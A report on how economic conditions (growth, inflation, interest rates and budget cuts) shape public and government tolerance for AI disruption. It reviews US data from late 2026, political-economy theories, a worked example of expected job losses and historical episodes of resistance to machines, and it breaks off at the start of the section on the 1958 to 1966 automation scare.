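# How Growth, Austerity and Interest Rates Affect Public and Government Tolerance for AI Disruption

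## The question and the US economy in late 2026

Governments decide how freely companies may build and sell artificial intelligence, and they do so under changing conditions of growth, inflation and public finances. Political economists have long studied how these conditions affect public attitudes to foreign trade and new machinery. Whether they also affect attitudes to AI is a newer question, and it matters for regulation. If people tolerate more disruption when the economy is growing, AI companies can move quickly in a boom but could face sudden restrictions in a recession. But a recession might also make voters so eager for investment and jobs that they lose interest in new rules.

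AI is unpopular in the United States in late 2026, even though output is growing fast and unemployment is low. This is hard to reconcile with the view that economic growth makes people more accepting of AI.

### What the terms mean

A country's macroeconomic regime is its prevailing combination of growth, unemployment, inflation, interest rates and government budget policy. Each of these terms has an everyday meaning that differs a little from its official one.

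Growth is the rise in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, after statisticians take out the effect of rising prices. The United States publishes it as an annual rate, which is how much GDP would grow if one quarter's pace lasted a full year. The news agency IANS reports in *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) that an annual rate of 4.3% was an actual rise of 1.1% over three months. GDP measures how much a country produces, not who receives it.

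The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), counts people as unemployed only if they have no work, are available for it and have looked for it in the past four weeks. The unemployment rate is their share of the labour force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. So the rate can fall without anybody finding work. If 96 out of 100 people have jobs and the other four are looking, the rate is 4%. If one of the four gives up, three people out of 99 are looking, and the rate is about 3%.

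Inflation is the pace at which average prices rise. When it slows, prices still go up, only less quickly, which is one reason anger about grocery prices can outlast the inflation that caused it. Interest rates are the price of borrowing. A central bank sets a short-term rate, while lenders in the market set the long-term rate, on loans of ten years or more, which strongly influences mortgage rates and the cost of government debt. Budget policy is what a government taxes and spends. Austerity means cutting spending or raising taxes to reduce the deficit, and it can reduce compensation, the public help (benefits, retraining, wage insurance) for people who lose from a change.

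AI disruption means the losses and upheaval that AI causes, including lost jobs, lower pay, higher local costs and safety incidents. Public tolerance is how far people accept AI development, as seen in polls, votes and protest. These measures can disagree. Someone may tell a pollster that AI frightens them but vote on petrol prices, and a year with little protest may reflect inattention more than consent. State tolerance is how far governments let AI companies build, release and deploy without new restrictions. It can differ from public tolerance for long periods, because officials also care about tax revenue, investment and rivalry with other countries.

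### Models, workplaces and data centres

Tolerance for "AI" is hard to measure well because the term is too broad. People who object to AI may mean the models that companies build and release, the use of AI at work, or data centres, and they may oppose one of these without opposing the others. A homeowner who fights a data centre because of noise and electricity bills may use a chatbot every day. A translator who has lost clients to AI may have no opinion on whether a government should test models before release. Someone who fears AI-run cyberattacks may be glad to have AI do the accounts.

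The power to act on AI is also split among different bodies. National governments, and some state governments in the United States, write rules for models. Employers and unions bargain over AI at work, within the limits of labour law. Data centres need land, power and permits, so they need approval from local councils and utility regulators, where a few hundred determined residents can block a project.

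Economic conditions probably affect attitudes to workplace AI, data centres and AI models differently. Weak hiring most directly affects views of workplace AI. Inflation and interest rates matter for data centres, which compete for electricity and building materials and which companies partly finance with debt. The link to models is the least obvious, since fear of a dangerous system has no clear connection to food prices. A recession could therefore harden opinion on workplace AI and leave opinion on model safety unchanged. A town's vote against a data centre is poor evidence that its residents want stricter rules for the companies that train models, although blocking construction would slow those companies too.

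### The US economy in early December 2026

The US economy grew strongly in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second. The government had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026, Axios) attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment in software and the AI build-out. Private demand, which excludes trade, inventories and government spending, rose at a 5.8% rate.

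Some of the upgrade comes from a change in measurement. According to IANS, the extra software investment came mainly from revised price data, which statisticians use to adjust software spending for inflation. Growth estimates are often revised. In *GDP Price Index* (2026), the Bureau of Economic Analysis put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 2.0% in April, 1.6% in May, 2.1% in June and 2.5% in September. The next estimate for the third quarter is due on 23 December. President Donald Trump has called for an investigation of the upward revision to third-quarter growth, alleging that it was deliberate, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). A single quarter is weak evidence, but growth has clearly picked up since the end of 2025, when it was close to zero.

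The job figures are harder to interpret. Payrolls, the count of jobs outside farming, fell by 6,000 in November. Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The official description of employment as "essentially unchanged", repeated in Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026), is fair, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000 jobs. The revisions to earlier months matter more. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows September's gain revised from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000.

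Unemployment still fell, from 4.1% to 4.0%, because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year, Rainey reported. The number of unemployed people fell by about as much in the month, from roughly 7.1 million to 6.9 million, so new jobs explain little or none of the drop in the rate. These figures come from a survey of about 60,000 households, which is noisier than the payroll survey of employers. The labour force had also grown by 421,000 in October, so the one-month fall could be chance, though the fall over the year is less likely to be.

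Average hourly earnings rose 3.0% in the year to November while prices rose about 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7% less than a year earlier. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called this wage growth the lowest in more than five years. Inflation on the Federal Reserve's preferred index rose to 3.8% in October, Brown reported, and inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled that month.

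The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, aims for 2% inflation. It raised its benchmark rate in September 2026 for the first time in three years, against Trump's demands for cuts, and on 28 October it held the rate at 3.75% to 4%. *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that two officials voted for a further quarter-point rise at that meeting. Investors then expected a rise in December, and economists still expected an increase after the weak November payrolls, according to *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (Global News, 2026). Government spending added to output in the third quarter, which does not look like austerity, but the growth figures give only a partial picture of budget policy. GDP counts what governments buy but not the benefits they pay, so a cut to the safety net would not show up directly.

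The labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, is one measure of who gains from the growth. The rest goes to profits, rents, interest and the self-employed, among others. The labour share tends to fall when hourly pay, after inflation, grows more slowly than output per hour, so it can fall for years while output rises.

Slow hiring is harder to trace to a cause than a wave of layoffs. Payroll figures count jobs but don't record why a company left a post unfilled, so they cannot show how much of the slowdown comes from AI. The form of the loss may matter as much politically as its cause. A laid-off clerk knows what happened and has colleagues in the same position, while a graduate who applies for eighty office jobs and ends up working in a café counts as employed and may never find out whether AI was involved.

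"A good economy" can mean several things. At the end of 2026, output, investment and the unemployment rate look good, but hiring, borrowing costs and the buying power of an hour's pay do not. Economists disagreed even over the same November report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", because a country at full employment has few idle people left to hire. Long called it "shockingly weak", a sign that employers are neither hiring nor firing. Both readings fit the numbers. Rainey quotes a third economist, Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas, who sees a new normal of slow job growth and rising productivity.

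Economic conditions also differ between people and places in ways the averages don't show. The Chinese financial journalist 牛 (2026) wrote in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* that high-income households, richer from the earlier rise in share prices, were still the main source of consumption growth. Second-quarter output rose at a 4.0% rate in New York and fell at a 2.3% rate in West Virginia. In October unemployment was 2.6% among graduates aged 25 and over, and 6.6% among Black workers. Rugaber reported that consumers in general had soured on the economy before the November midterm elections, partly because of expensive petrol, groceries and clothing. Any prediction of tolerance for AI based on the state of the economy therefore needs to specify which part of the economy and which people it refers to.

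### Growth and AI affect each other

A further difficulty with nearly every comparison between economic conditions and attitudes to AI is that AI spending is itself changing those conditions. Business investment rose at a 16.1% annual rate in the third quarter, with servers, network equipment and software among the main drivers, according to 牛. Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh said in October that investment had reached a historically high share of GDP, led by high-tech spending (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). AI investment also helped factories add 13,000 jobs in November. But Rugaber lists the AI build-out among the forces pushing up prices, which affects interest rates. Much of the hardware is also imported, and imports weighed heavily on third-quarter growth.

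Suppose growth really does make people more tolerant of AI, while the AI build-out annoys them by other routes, such as higher bills or fear for their jobs. Write T for tolerance, G for growth and A for AI investment, each measured from its average, and let

T = bG − cA + e and G = dA + u.

Here b is the true effect of growth on tolerance, c is the annoyance that AI investment causes directly, and d is its contribution to growth; e and u are unrelated influences. A researcher who compares only tolerance and growth will find a slope of

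b − cd × Var(A)/Var(G),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much something fluctuates. If b is 1, c is 2, d is 1 and AI accounts for half the variance in growth, the slope comes out at exactly zero. Growth buys acceptance in this example, and the data show no sign of it. The United States of 2026, with its fast growth and unpopular AI, could be such a case, or growth may simply buy nothing. The national figures alone cannot settle which.

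Tolerance may also cause growth, because a government that leaves AI companies alone may attract more data centres. A comparison of many countries would then show faster growth where governments are more tolerant, even if growth had not made any government more lenient.

An ideal test would use an economic change that AI did not cause and that affected some people or places but not other, similar ones. For example, a mine might close, for reasons unrelated to AI, in one of two similar regions with the same kinds of jobs at risk from AI and the same number of planned data centres. Researchers would ask residents of both regions separately about models, workplace AI and data centres, before and after the closure, and then trace any effect of their views on votes and officials' decisions. They would do the same for inflation, interest rates and cuts in public services, since each might have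 a different effect. No known study does all this. AI has been a mass political issue for only a few years, less than most full business cycles, and a country has only one national interest rate at a time.

Each kind of available evidence meets only some of the requirements for answering the question. The history of resistance to machines records actual protests and government responses under varied conditions, but the machines were different. Studies of import competition and industrial robots come closest to showing cause, because they use outside events to compare similar places, but they don't study AI. Polls measure opinions about AI itself but cannot separate the economy's influence from everything else that changed in the same months. Survey experiments can, because researchers vary the conditions at random, but they record only what people say about a described situation. Elections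 and government actions are the behaviour that ultimately matters, but there are still few of them to compare.

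## Theories of why economic conditions would change tolerance

Political economists have at least six theories of how the economy affects public or government tolerance for disruption. They developed these theories to explain attitudes to immigrants, trade, pollution and banks, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. Some of the theories are about voters, and others are about officials, who may do the opposite of what voters want.

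### Growth and generosity

The economist Benjamin Friedman (2006), in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, argues that people become more open, generous and democratic when their living standards rise, and less so when their living standards stall. Friedman (2007), in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy*, explains this by arguing that people judge how well off they are by comparing themselves both with how they or their families used to live and with the people around them. If satisfaction from one comparison can partly replace satisfaction from the other, a woman who lives better than her parents did will care less about staying ahead of her neighbours. She will then have less reason to resent an immigrant who is catching up with her or to begrudge help for the poor. Once her own living standards stop rising, she can get this satisfaction only from staying ahead of others.

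Friedman's evidence is mostly historical. Anti-immigrant agitation returned to the United States during the long farm depression of the 1880s and 1890s, and Congress passed harsh immigration quotas in 1921 and 1924, after two downturns. It liberalised the rules in 1965, in the middle of a long expansion. But American society became more open during the country's largest slump, in the 1930s. Friedman thinks this may be because the hardship was so widespread that people felt they were all in it together. He also lists European exceptions, such as Bismarck's introduction of social insurance in Germany in the 1880s, and claims only a general tendency. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to use for forecasting. If an ordinary recession makes people harsher and a very deep one makes them kinder, we would need to know how deep a recession will be to predict its effect.

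The idea that one satisfaction can replace the other is also an assumption. In early 2021 Friedman told the podcaster Joe Walker, in *The Moral Causes And Consequences Of Economic Growth*, that he had many historical examples of it but no theoretical argument. Walker suggested the economist Albert Hirschman's "tunnel effect". Drivers stuck in a two-lane tunnel cheer up when the other lane starts to move, because they expect their own lane to follow. If it doesn't, they end up angrier than before. By this logic, early gains for AI companies and their investors might make everyone else more patient, but not for long.

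Friedman writes about tolerance of people, such as minorities, immigrants and the poor, which doesn't necessarily extend to AI. He also observes that people have nearly always resisted the changes growth brings to work and to the distribution of power. He suggests that rising living standards may make people more careful on behalf of later generations, which could mean more caution about AI in a boom.

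Friedman counts only growth that raises living standards for a clear majority. He points out that from the early 1970s to the early 1990s the median American family's income barely beat inflation, although GDP grew and unemployment was mostly low. The US economy of late 2026 does not refute his theory, because output is again growing while pay lags behind prices. The theory predicts that tolerance will rise in a widely shared boom, rise little or not at all in a narrow one, and fall in a recession. Budget cuts would reduce tolerance if they lowered most people's living standards.

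### Compensation

People may instead accept disruption as one side of a bargain. The political scientist John Ruggie (1982) used this idea in *International Regimes, Transactions, and Change* to explain the shape of the world economy after the Second World War. Under the nineteenth-century gold standard, governments mostly let international money flows determine incomes and prices at home. Between the wars they no longer accepted this. Ruggie argues that efforts to restore the gold standard failed because governments now wanted to protect employment.

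The postwar settlement kept trade open but let each government cushion its own people, a compromise Ruggie called "embedded liberalism". For example, a country that ran short of foreign currency could get short-term help from the new International Monetary Fund. If the shortage lasted, the country could change its exchange rate, and the Fund could not object on the ground that the country's social policies had caused the shortage.

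In *Why do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?*, the economist Dani Rodrik (1998) found that countries more exposed to trade tend to have bigger governments, in both rich and poor countries, which fits the bargain. An earlier version of the paper traced this pattern to risk. Openness went with bigger government only where a country's export earnings were uncertain, for instance because it sold only a few products. *On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size* (2019) proposes that the link depends on democracy as well as on volatile export prices, since people who want security need some way to make their government pay for it.

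These studies suggest that governments spend more where the economy is riskier, but they don't show that the spending won public consent. Surveys come closer to showing that. The economist Stefanie Stantcheva (2022), in *Understanding of Trade*, surveyed about 3,900 Americans in 2019 and 2020. Respondents who expected trade to hurt some people still supported it if they believed that the government could help the losers in other ways. What mattered was the belief that help was possible, which is easier to create than help itself and probably easier to lose. Compensation can also cause resentment. Stantcheva cites research by Naoi suggesting that during the Great Recession of 2007–09 people increasingly resented aid to those who seemed less needy, and turned to protectionism instead.

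On this theory, economic growth matters mainly because it increases government revenue. A recession need not reduce tolerance if benefits expand as people lose their jobs. Budget cuts are the main danger, particularly if they come just as many people are starting to need help.

### Security and the demand for rules

People may also want regulation once they feel they can afford it. The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), a history of business lobbying in the United States, that companies have the most political power when they are in economic trouble. In his account, as summarised by Kirkus Reviews (1989), environmental and consumer groups became industry's main opponents during the boom of the 1960s and got Congress to pass laws on road safety, workplace safety and clean air and water. After the oil embargo of 1973, the economy stagnated and companies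 hired many more lobbyists. The Carter and Reagan administrations then softened environmental and car-safety rules to help carmakers and steelmakers.

In Vogel's account, voters become less willing to accept expensive rules during a downturn, while companies' claims of hardship become more convincing. In *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (2010), Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that concern about climate change fell as unemployment rose. They attribute to Vogel the view that costly regulation seems more feasible in good times.

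The dates of major US regulations only loosely fit the theory that prosperity increases demand for regulation. Congress passed major laws on air pollution and workplace safety in December 1970, at the end of a year of recession, and a law on toxic chemicals in 1976, after a much worse one. A decade of prosperity probably mattered more than growth in the latest quarter. If so, a single short recession might do little to weaken demand for AI rules.

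Robert Durr (1993) argued in *What Moves Policy Sentiment?* that people's expectations about the economy shape their policy preferences. Using quarterly American data from 1968 to 1988, he found that the public moved towards liberal domestic policies, meaning a more active government, when it expected a strong economy, and to the right when it expected decline. *How does the economy shape policy preferences?* (2013) extended the analysis beyond Durr's period and found that the relationship broke down. A rival model, in which inflation and unemployment directly drive the public's mood, failed the same test. Durr's data covered only four recessions, so his result may have been partly due to chance.

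For AI, much depends on whether voters think a rule will leave them worse off. A town that refuses a data centre in a recession gives up visible construction jobs, while most voters would not notice any loss from a law that makes companies test their models before release. The theory therefore predicts fairly clearly that a recession would soften opposition to data centres, but gives much weaker grounds for expecting it to reduce support for rules on models.

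### Crashes and fading attention

Financial rules seem to follow disasters more closely than they follow the growth rate. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve" in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He starts from the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Banks therefore usually out-lobby investors and the public. But after a crash the public is angry, and ambitious politicians gain by turning that anger into a law. Then the anger fades and the banks regain their advantage. Regulators write the detailed rules timidly and enforce them weakly, and eventually Congress repeals some of them.

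*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) traces the cycle of crisis, regulation and retreat back to 1720, when a crash in South Sea Company shares led Britain's Parliament to ban joint-stock companies without a royal charter. The company supported the ban to shut out competitors. The American securities and banking laws that followed the crash of 1929 lasted largely untouched until the 1980s. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis of 2008, was weakened much sooner. Regulators drafted limits on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them, and Congress raised the size at which a bank faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion.

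Coffee thinks the laws of the 1930s may have lasted longer because the crash had vivid villains and the reforms targeted them. The public could not easily see how a size threshold for banks related to the 2008 crisis. He also finds no similar retreat in the European Union, where no single party can take control and undo earlier reforms.

A boom makes it easier to loosen regulation but isn't necessary. Congress passed the JOBS Act, which eased rules for smaller companies, in 2012, when US unemployment was still about 8%. Lobbyists could argue that looser rules would create jobs, which is more persuasive when jobs are scarce.

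An ordinary recession would not start this cycle for AI, because few people would blame AI for it. A collapse in AI companies' share prices or a serious accident caused by an AI system might start it. Strict rules could then arrive quickly, even during a boom, and those whose purpose the public could understand would be most likely to last. Coffee's argument does not cover budget cuts, though a regulator that has lost staff would presumably enforce less.

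### Dependence on business investment

Officials have their own reasons to be lenient. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that business has a "privileged position" in politics because prosperity depends on its investment decisions. An official who expects a rule to make firms cancel projects, and voters to punish her for the lost jobs, may drop the rule without any lobbying. Political scientists call this the structural power of business. The sociologist Fred Block made a similar case in an essay that Jacobin republished as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (2020). He thought only exceptional circumstances, such as wars and deep depressions, loosen this constraint on officials, because business confidence then either matters less or has already collapsed.

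*Politics is no Match for Business* gives a recent example, Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where his company Tesla built a factory.

Vogel (1987), in *The new political science of corporate power*, contrasts Lindblom's view with one in which business is an interest group like any other, whose power varies with public opinion and the performance of the economy. The difference matters most in booms, since on both views governments go easy on companies in an ordinary recession. In Vogel's history, the long boom of the 1960s left companies politically weak, whereas on Lindblom's view a government in a boom still has to worry about losing the investment behind it. The AI build-out is behind much of US growth in 2026, so a government that wants the growth to continue has an obvious reason not to upset the companies doing the building.

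The risk of losing investment probably puts more pressure on governors and local councils than on Congress, because a company can build its next data centre in another state, but few AI companies could afford to leave the American market. Cuts to public budgets would add to the pressure, because a government short of money has a greater need for tax revenue from new investment.

This theory is hard to test. If officials drop a rule before proposing it, they leave no record of the decision. And a government with few AI rules may simply agree with the companies.

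### Exposure, status and blame

The state of the national economy may matter much less than any of these theories imply. Trade economists expect people's views to depend on how likely imports are to cost them their jobs or pay, and they have two standard models of who is at risk. If workers can't easily change industries, trade hurts everyone in an industry that competes with imports, whatever their skills. If they can, trade in a rich country tends to hurt less-skilled workers in every industry. Stantcheva reviews studies that support each model. Applied to AI, the first model would predict opposition from particular occupations, such as translators and illustrators. The second would predict a divide by skill, though with AI the losers could include many graduates.

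In an experiment, Stantcheva also prompted some respondents to think about how trade affected them as consumers and others to think about the threat to their jobs. The first group's views did not change, but the second group's support for open trade fell. People whose work was exposed to trade were also less likely to believe that it lowered prices or encouraged growth in the country as a whole. Good national figures may therefore do little to persuade people who have had a bad experience.

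Exposure includes more than financial loss. Stantcheva cites research by Mansfield and Mutz, who found that people's attitudes to trade depended more on what they thought it did to the country, and on their anxiety about outsiders, than on their own finances. Loss of status could similarly affect attitudes to AI. An illustrator who keeps her income by correcting machine-made pictures may still feel that she has lost her profession. Tolerance also depends on whom people blame, because they can only organise against someone they hold responsible. A worker who loses her job in a slump may blame the president or the banks, but if her employer announces that software will do her work, she is more likely to blame AI.

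If this theory is right, booms and recessions should have little effect on national opinion, and opposition should be strongest where people have visibly lost something because of AI. Budget cuts would matter mostly in places that were already losing jobs. The theory's weakness is that it can't easily explain a sharp swing in opinion within a year, because exposure changes slowly.

### Why job losses and recessions arrive together

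Exposure depends partly on the economy, because firms replace workers with machines more in some years than in others. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied routine occupations, whose tasks follow set procedures, such as clerical work and assembly. They found that essentially all American job losses in these occupations over several decades happened during downturns, and that the jobs did not come back in the recoveries.

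Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn, in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), compared American cities using online job adverts. Employers raised their skill requirements more in cities that the Great Recession hit harder, and the requirements were still higher at the end of 2015. These employers also tended to invest more in equipment. Comparing cities over the same years gives better evidence of cause than a national trend does.

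Firms have good reasons to wait for a recession before reorganising work around software. Reorganising an office reduces output less when there are few orders to fill, and a manager who is already making layoffs can cut the posts that software could cover. Skilled people are also easier to hire when many are looking for work.

Both studies are about older technologies, and AI may not follow the pattern. If it does, a recession would cause more people to lose their jobs to AI when new jobs are hardest to find. If AI then became less popular, the cause could be these job losses or the wider economy.

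### A worked example

A simple sum shows how hiring and the safety net combine. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year, has a 5% chance each year of losing her job to AI, and gains $800 a year because AI makes the things she buys cheaper. Her expected loss in a year is

0.05 × $50,000 × (months jobless ÷ 12) × (1 − share of pay replaced).

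Suppose a laid-off worker needs three months to find a job when employers are hiring and nine months when they aren't, and that benefits replace either 60% or 20% of her pay.

| Months jobless | Share of pay replaced | Expected loss | Net effect after the $800 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | $250 | +$550 |
| 3 | 20% | $500 | +$300 |
| 9 | 60% | $750 | +$50 |
| 9 | 20% | $1,500 | −$700 |

She is worse off only when hiring is slow and benefits are low. Because the terms multiply, the same austerity cut to benefits costs her $250 a year in a boom, when hiring is quick, and $750 in a recession, when it is slow.

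The calculation assumes a constant 5% chance of displacement, but if firms automate more in recessions, that chance will rise just as finding work takes longer. At 8%, the risk of nine months without work would cost her $1,200 on average, even with the generous benefits, and leave her $400 worse off overall.

The biggest omission from this calculation is lasting loss of pay. If her next job pays 10% less for five years, she loses another $25,000, or an expected $1,250 a year at a 5% risk of losing her job. She would then lose overall even with quick hiring and generous benefits. The calculation also leaves out status and the fear felt by people who never lose their jobs. In any one year, 95 workers out of 100 gain $800, or about $15 a week, which they may not notice or may not credit to AI. The other five each lose $5,000 to $30,000 in pay, before counting the $800 gain.

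### What each theory predicts

The theory of generosity holds that hard times make people less open to change, so it predicts that a recession would raise support for limits on AI. The theory of security predicts the opposite, because it holds that people demand rules only when they feel secure. Both could be partly right, since fear of layoffs might raise support for limits on workplace AI even as support for safety testing of models falls. The predictions about AI are extrapolated from the theories, and those about budget cuts are the least certain, because only the compensation theory deals with budget cuts directly.

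| Theory | Boom | Recession | Squeeze on budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth makes people generous | More tolerance, if most people gain | Less tolerance, more demand for limits | Less tolerance, if most people's living standards fall |
| Compensation buys consent | Tolerance holds if losers get help | Tolerance holds if benefits expand | Tolerance falls, most where jobs are going |
| People want rules when they feel secure | More demand for regulation | Less demand, especially for rules that seem costly | Less demand, if people feel less secure |
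| Rules follow crashes and then erode | Rules loosen as attention fades | Little change, unless people blame AI for a crash or accident | Weaker enforcement |
| Governments defer to firms they depend on | Leniency, especially if AI drives the growth | More leniency, except perhaps in a depression | More leniency, to attract investment and tax revenue |
| Exposure, status and blame decide | Little national change; opposition where AI costs people something | Opposition rises where AI displaces workers | Matters mainly in places already losing jobs |

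## Three historical cases of resistance to machines

Three historical episodes come up repeatedly in arguments about AI: machine-breaking in England between 1811 and 1832, the 1930s debate over "technological unemployment", and an American scare about automation from about 1958 to 1966. For each, this section describes what was happening to prices, wages and jobs, who resisted, what the state did, and what ended the episode.

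### The Luddites, 1811 to 1817

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines, usually at night and in small bands, in the name of a legendary apprentice, Ned Ludd. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811, reached Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812 and later broke out in Leicestershire and Derbyshire, according to The National Archives.

Britain was at war with Napoleon, and the government's Orders in Council, which barred trade with France and its allies, cut British cloth-makers off from many foreign customers. Goods piled up in warehouses while factories laid off workers and cut the wages of the rest, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 made food much more expensive just as pay fell. The Victorian Web, a history site, calls the slump England's worst trade depression since the 1760s.

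Many of the rebels were skilled men who had served seven-year apprenticeships. They objected to employers who used machines and cheap, untrained workers to push down wages and turn out poor cloth that damaged the trade's reputation. According to a history page from Murray State University, hunger and the loss of foreign markets threatened these workers more than machines did. The dates fit that view. Powered machines for finishing wool had existed since the mid-eighteenth century, EBSCO notes, and skilled workers and small workshop owners had blocked them. The violence came decades after the machines appeared, during a slump, and flared up again in 1816, in another slump that followed the war.

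The government sided with the machine owners and sent about 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808, according to Carl Benedikt Frey and Ebrahim Rahbari's *Automation and its enemies* (2019). In February 1812 ministers asked Parliament to make breaking stocking and lace frames a capital crime. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Liverpool acknowledged that parts of the bill were new and insisted that the government had done all it could under existing law. Hansard also records another peer's complaint that ministers had produced no documents to support the bill. He thought it would defeat itself, since people reluctant to see frame-breakers transported to the colonies were unlikely to help hang them. The bill became law on 20 March, and a special court at York hanged 17 men the following January.

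It is hard to tell whether the hangings or better trade ended the attacks, because the two came close together. The government withdrew the Orders in Council in June 1812. On 25 July Earl Fitzwilliam, the king's representative in west Yorkshire, wrote to the home secretary that the area was much less alarming than people supposed, in a letter reproduced in the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*. The York executions were still six months away, although troops had already arrived. Fitzwilliam had a political reason to credit trade, because he belonged to the Whig opposition, which had campaigned against the Orders. He had blamed the disorder on "nothing but the want of trade".

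### The Swing riots, 1830 to 1832

The next big wave of machine-breaking was on farms. Labourers in southern and eastern England burned haystacks and barns, attacked officials and destroyed threshing machines, often after a threatening letter signed "Captain Swing". The weather in 1830 was unusually wet, and the harvest was poor. Poor relief was under strain, and landowners had enclosed much of the common land where labourers used to graze a cow or a few sheep.

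Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, was slow work by hand and had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Between August and December 1830, rioters attacked 514 of these machines. The army put down the revolt, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

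Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched newspaper advertisements and farm surveys for the machines in 9,674 parishes and matched the results to records of more than 3,000 riots. A riot broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of parishes with one.

This comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared a riot may have decided not to buy a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil, which had nothing to do with labourers' moods. Heavy clay soil in Britain holds water, and farmers grew less wheat on it. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, so parishes on clay had fewer machines. Going from no clay to all clay halved the number of machines and more than halved the riots. Clay parishes had not been calmer before 1830, which suggests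 that the soil affected riots through the machines. But a wet summer in 1830 could have hurt wheat districts more than others, and the comparison with earlier years can't rule that out.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A simple comparison gives about 0.4 extra riots per machine, while the soil method gives about 6.5. Much of the gap probably arises because the records miss most of the machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had an advertisement that mentioned one. If the records include about one machine in nine, each recorded machine stands for nine real ones, and the effect of a real machine is nearer to 6.5 ÷ 9, or about 0.7 riots. This correction is rough, but 0.7 is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

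Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots varied with local economic conditions. In the half of parishes nearest to any of 15 manufacturing centres, the link was only a third as strong as in the farther half. In their interpretation, labourers who could find factory work left instead of protesting. The link was stronger in districts where landowners had enclosed more of the land.

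Both findings are weaker than the main result. They rest on simple comparisons because the soil method lacks statistical power in half the sample, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive. Parishes counted as "near" a manufacturing centre could be up to about 74 km away, a distance at which a labourer would have had to move house to work there. Parishes far from industry also differed in other ways. Farm wages were generally lower in the south, for example, which could have made people readier to riot over any loss. Still, the findings compare parishes in one country, under one government and in the same months, so they are the best historical evidence that the chance of another job affects how people react to a machine.

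Voth told the American Economic Association that unrest becomes much more likely unless governments support the people who lose their jobs. The study did not test this claim. England already had poor relief, and the data were too limited to show whether discontent with it contributed to the riots.

The rioters may also have achieved more than the death sentences suggest. A 2017 draft of the same study, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting fell for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published version leaves this result out, so it still needs confirmation.

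### The 1930s debate

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous in 1930. In a passage that *More than programming?* (2023) quotes, he defined it as unemployment caused by people discovering ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected it to be temporary. By 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, and consumer prices had fallen by about a quarter since 1929.

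Almost nobody smashed machines, though many trade unionists, engineers and politicians blamed machinery for part of the unemployment. The unions' main response was to call for a shorter week that would share out the work. In April 1933 the US Senate passed a bill to limit most industrial work to 30 hours a week, but President Franklin Roosevelt's administration preferred its own recovery law, and the bill never became law.

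The government then hired people through the Works Progress Administration, which it set up in 1935 and which employed more than three million at its peak. Congress also gave workers a legal right to organise and created unemployment insurance that year, and in 1938 it set a national minimum wage and a standard working week. The government came closest to limiting machines in 1933, when its code for the cotton industry restricted mills to two 40-hour shifts a week to stop them from producing too much cloth and driving prices down. The Supreme Court struck down the law behind the code in 1935.

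Mass unemployment did not lead to limits on machines, for several plausible reasons. The slump hit trades that had barely mechanised as well as those that had, and banks and stockbrokers were easier to blame. Firms had also nearly stopped buying equipment, so a ban on new machines would have saved few jobs. Workers had votes and growing unions, which they used to seek immediate help. The government did not oppose restrictions in principle, since it had raised import tariffs in 1930.

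War production ended the debate over whether machines or weak spending had kept people out of work. Unemployment fell below 2% by 1943 even though factories had more machinery than before, which was good evidence that weak spending was the cause.

### The automation scare of 1958 to 1966

Twenty years later Americans were worrying about machines again, this time in a richer and fairly stable economy. Unemployment was about 3% at the end of the Korean War in 1953, but it rose in each recession and did not fall all the way back in the recoveries. In the recession of 1958 it averaged nearly 7%. Factories were installing automatic equipment in the same years, and many people connected it with the rise in unemployment.

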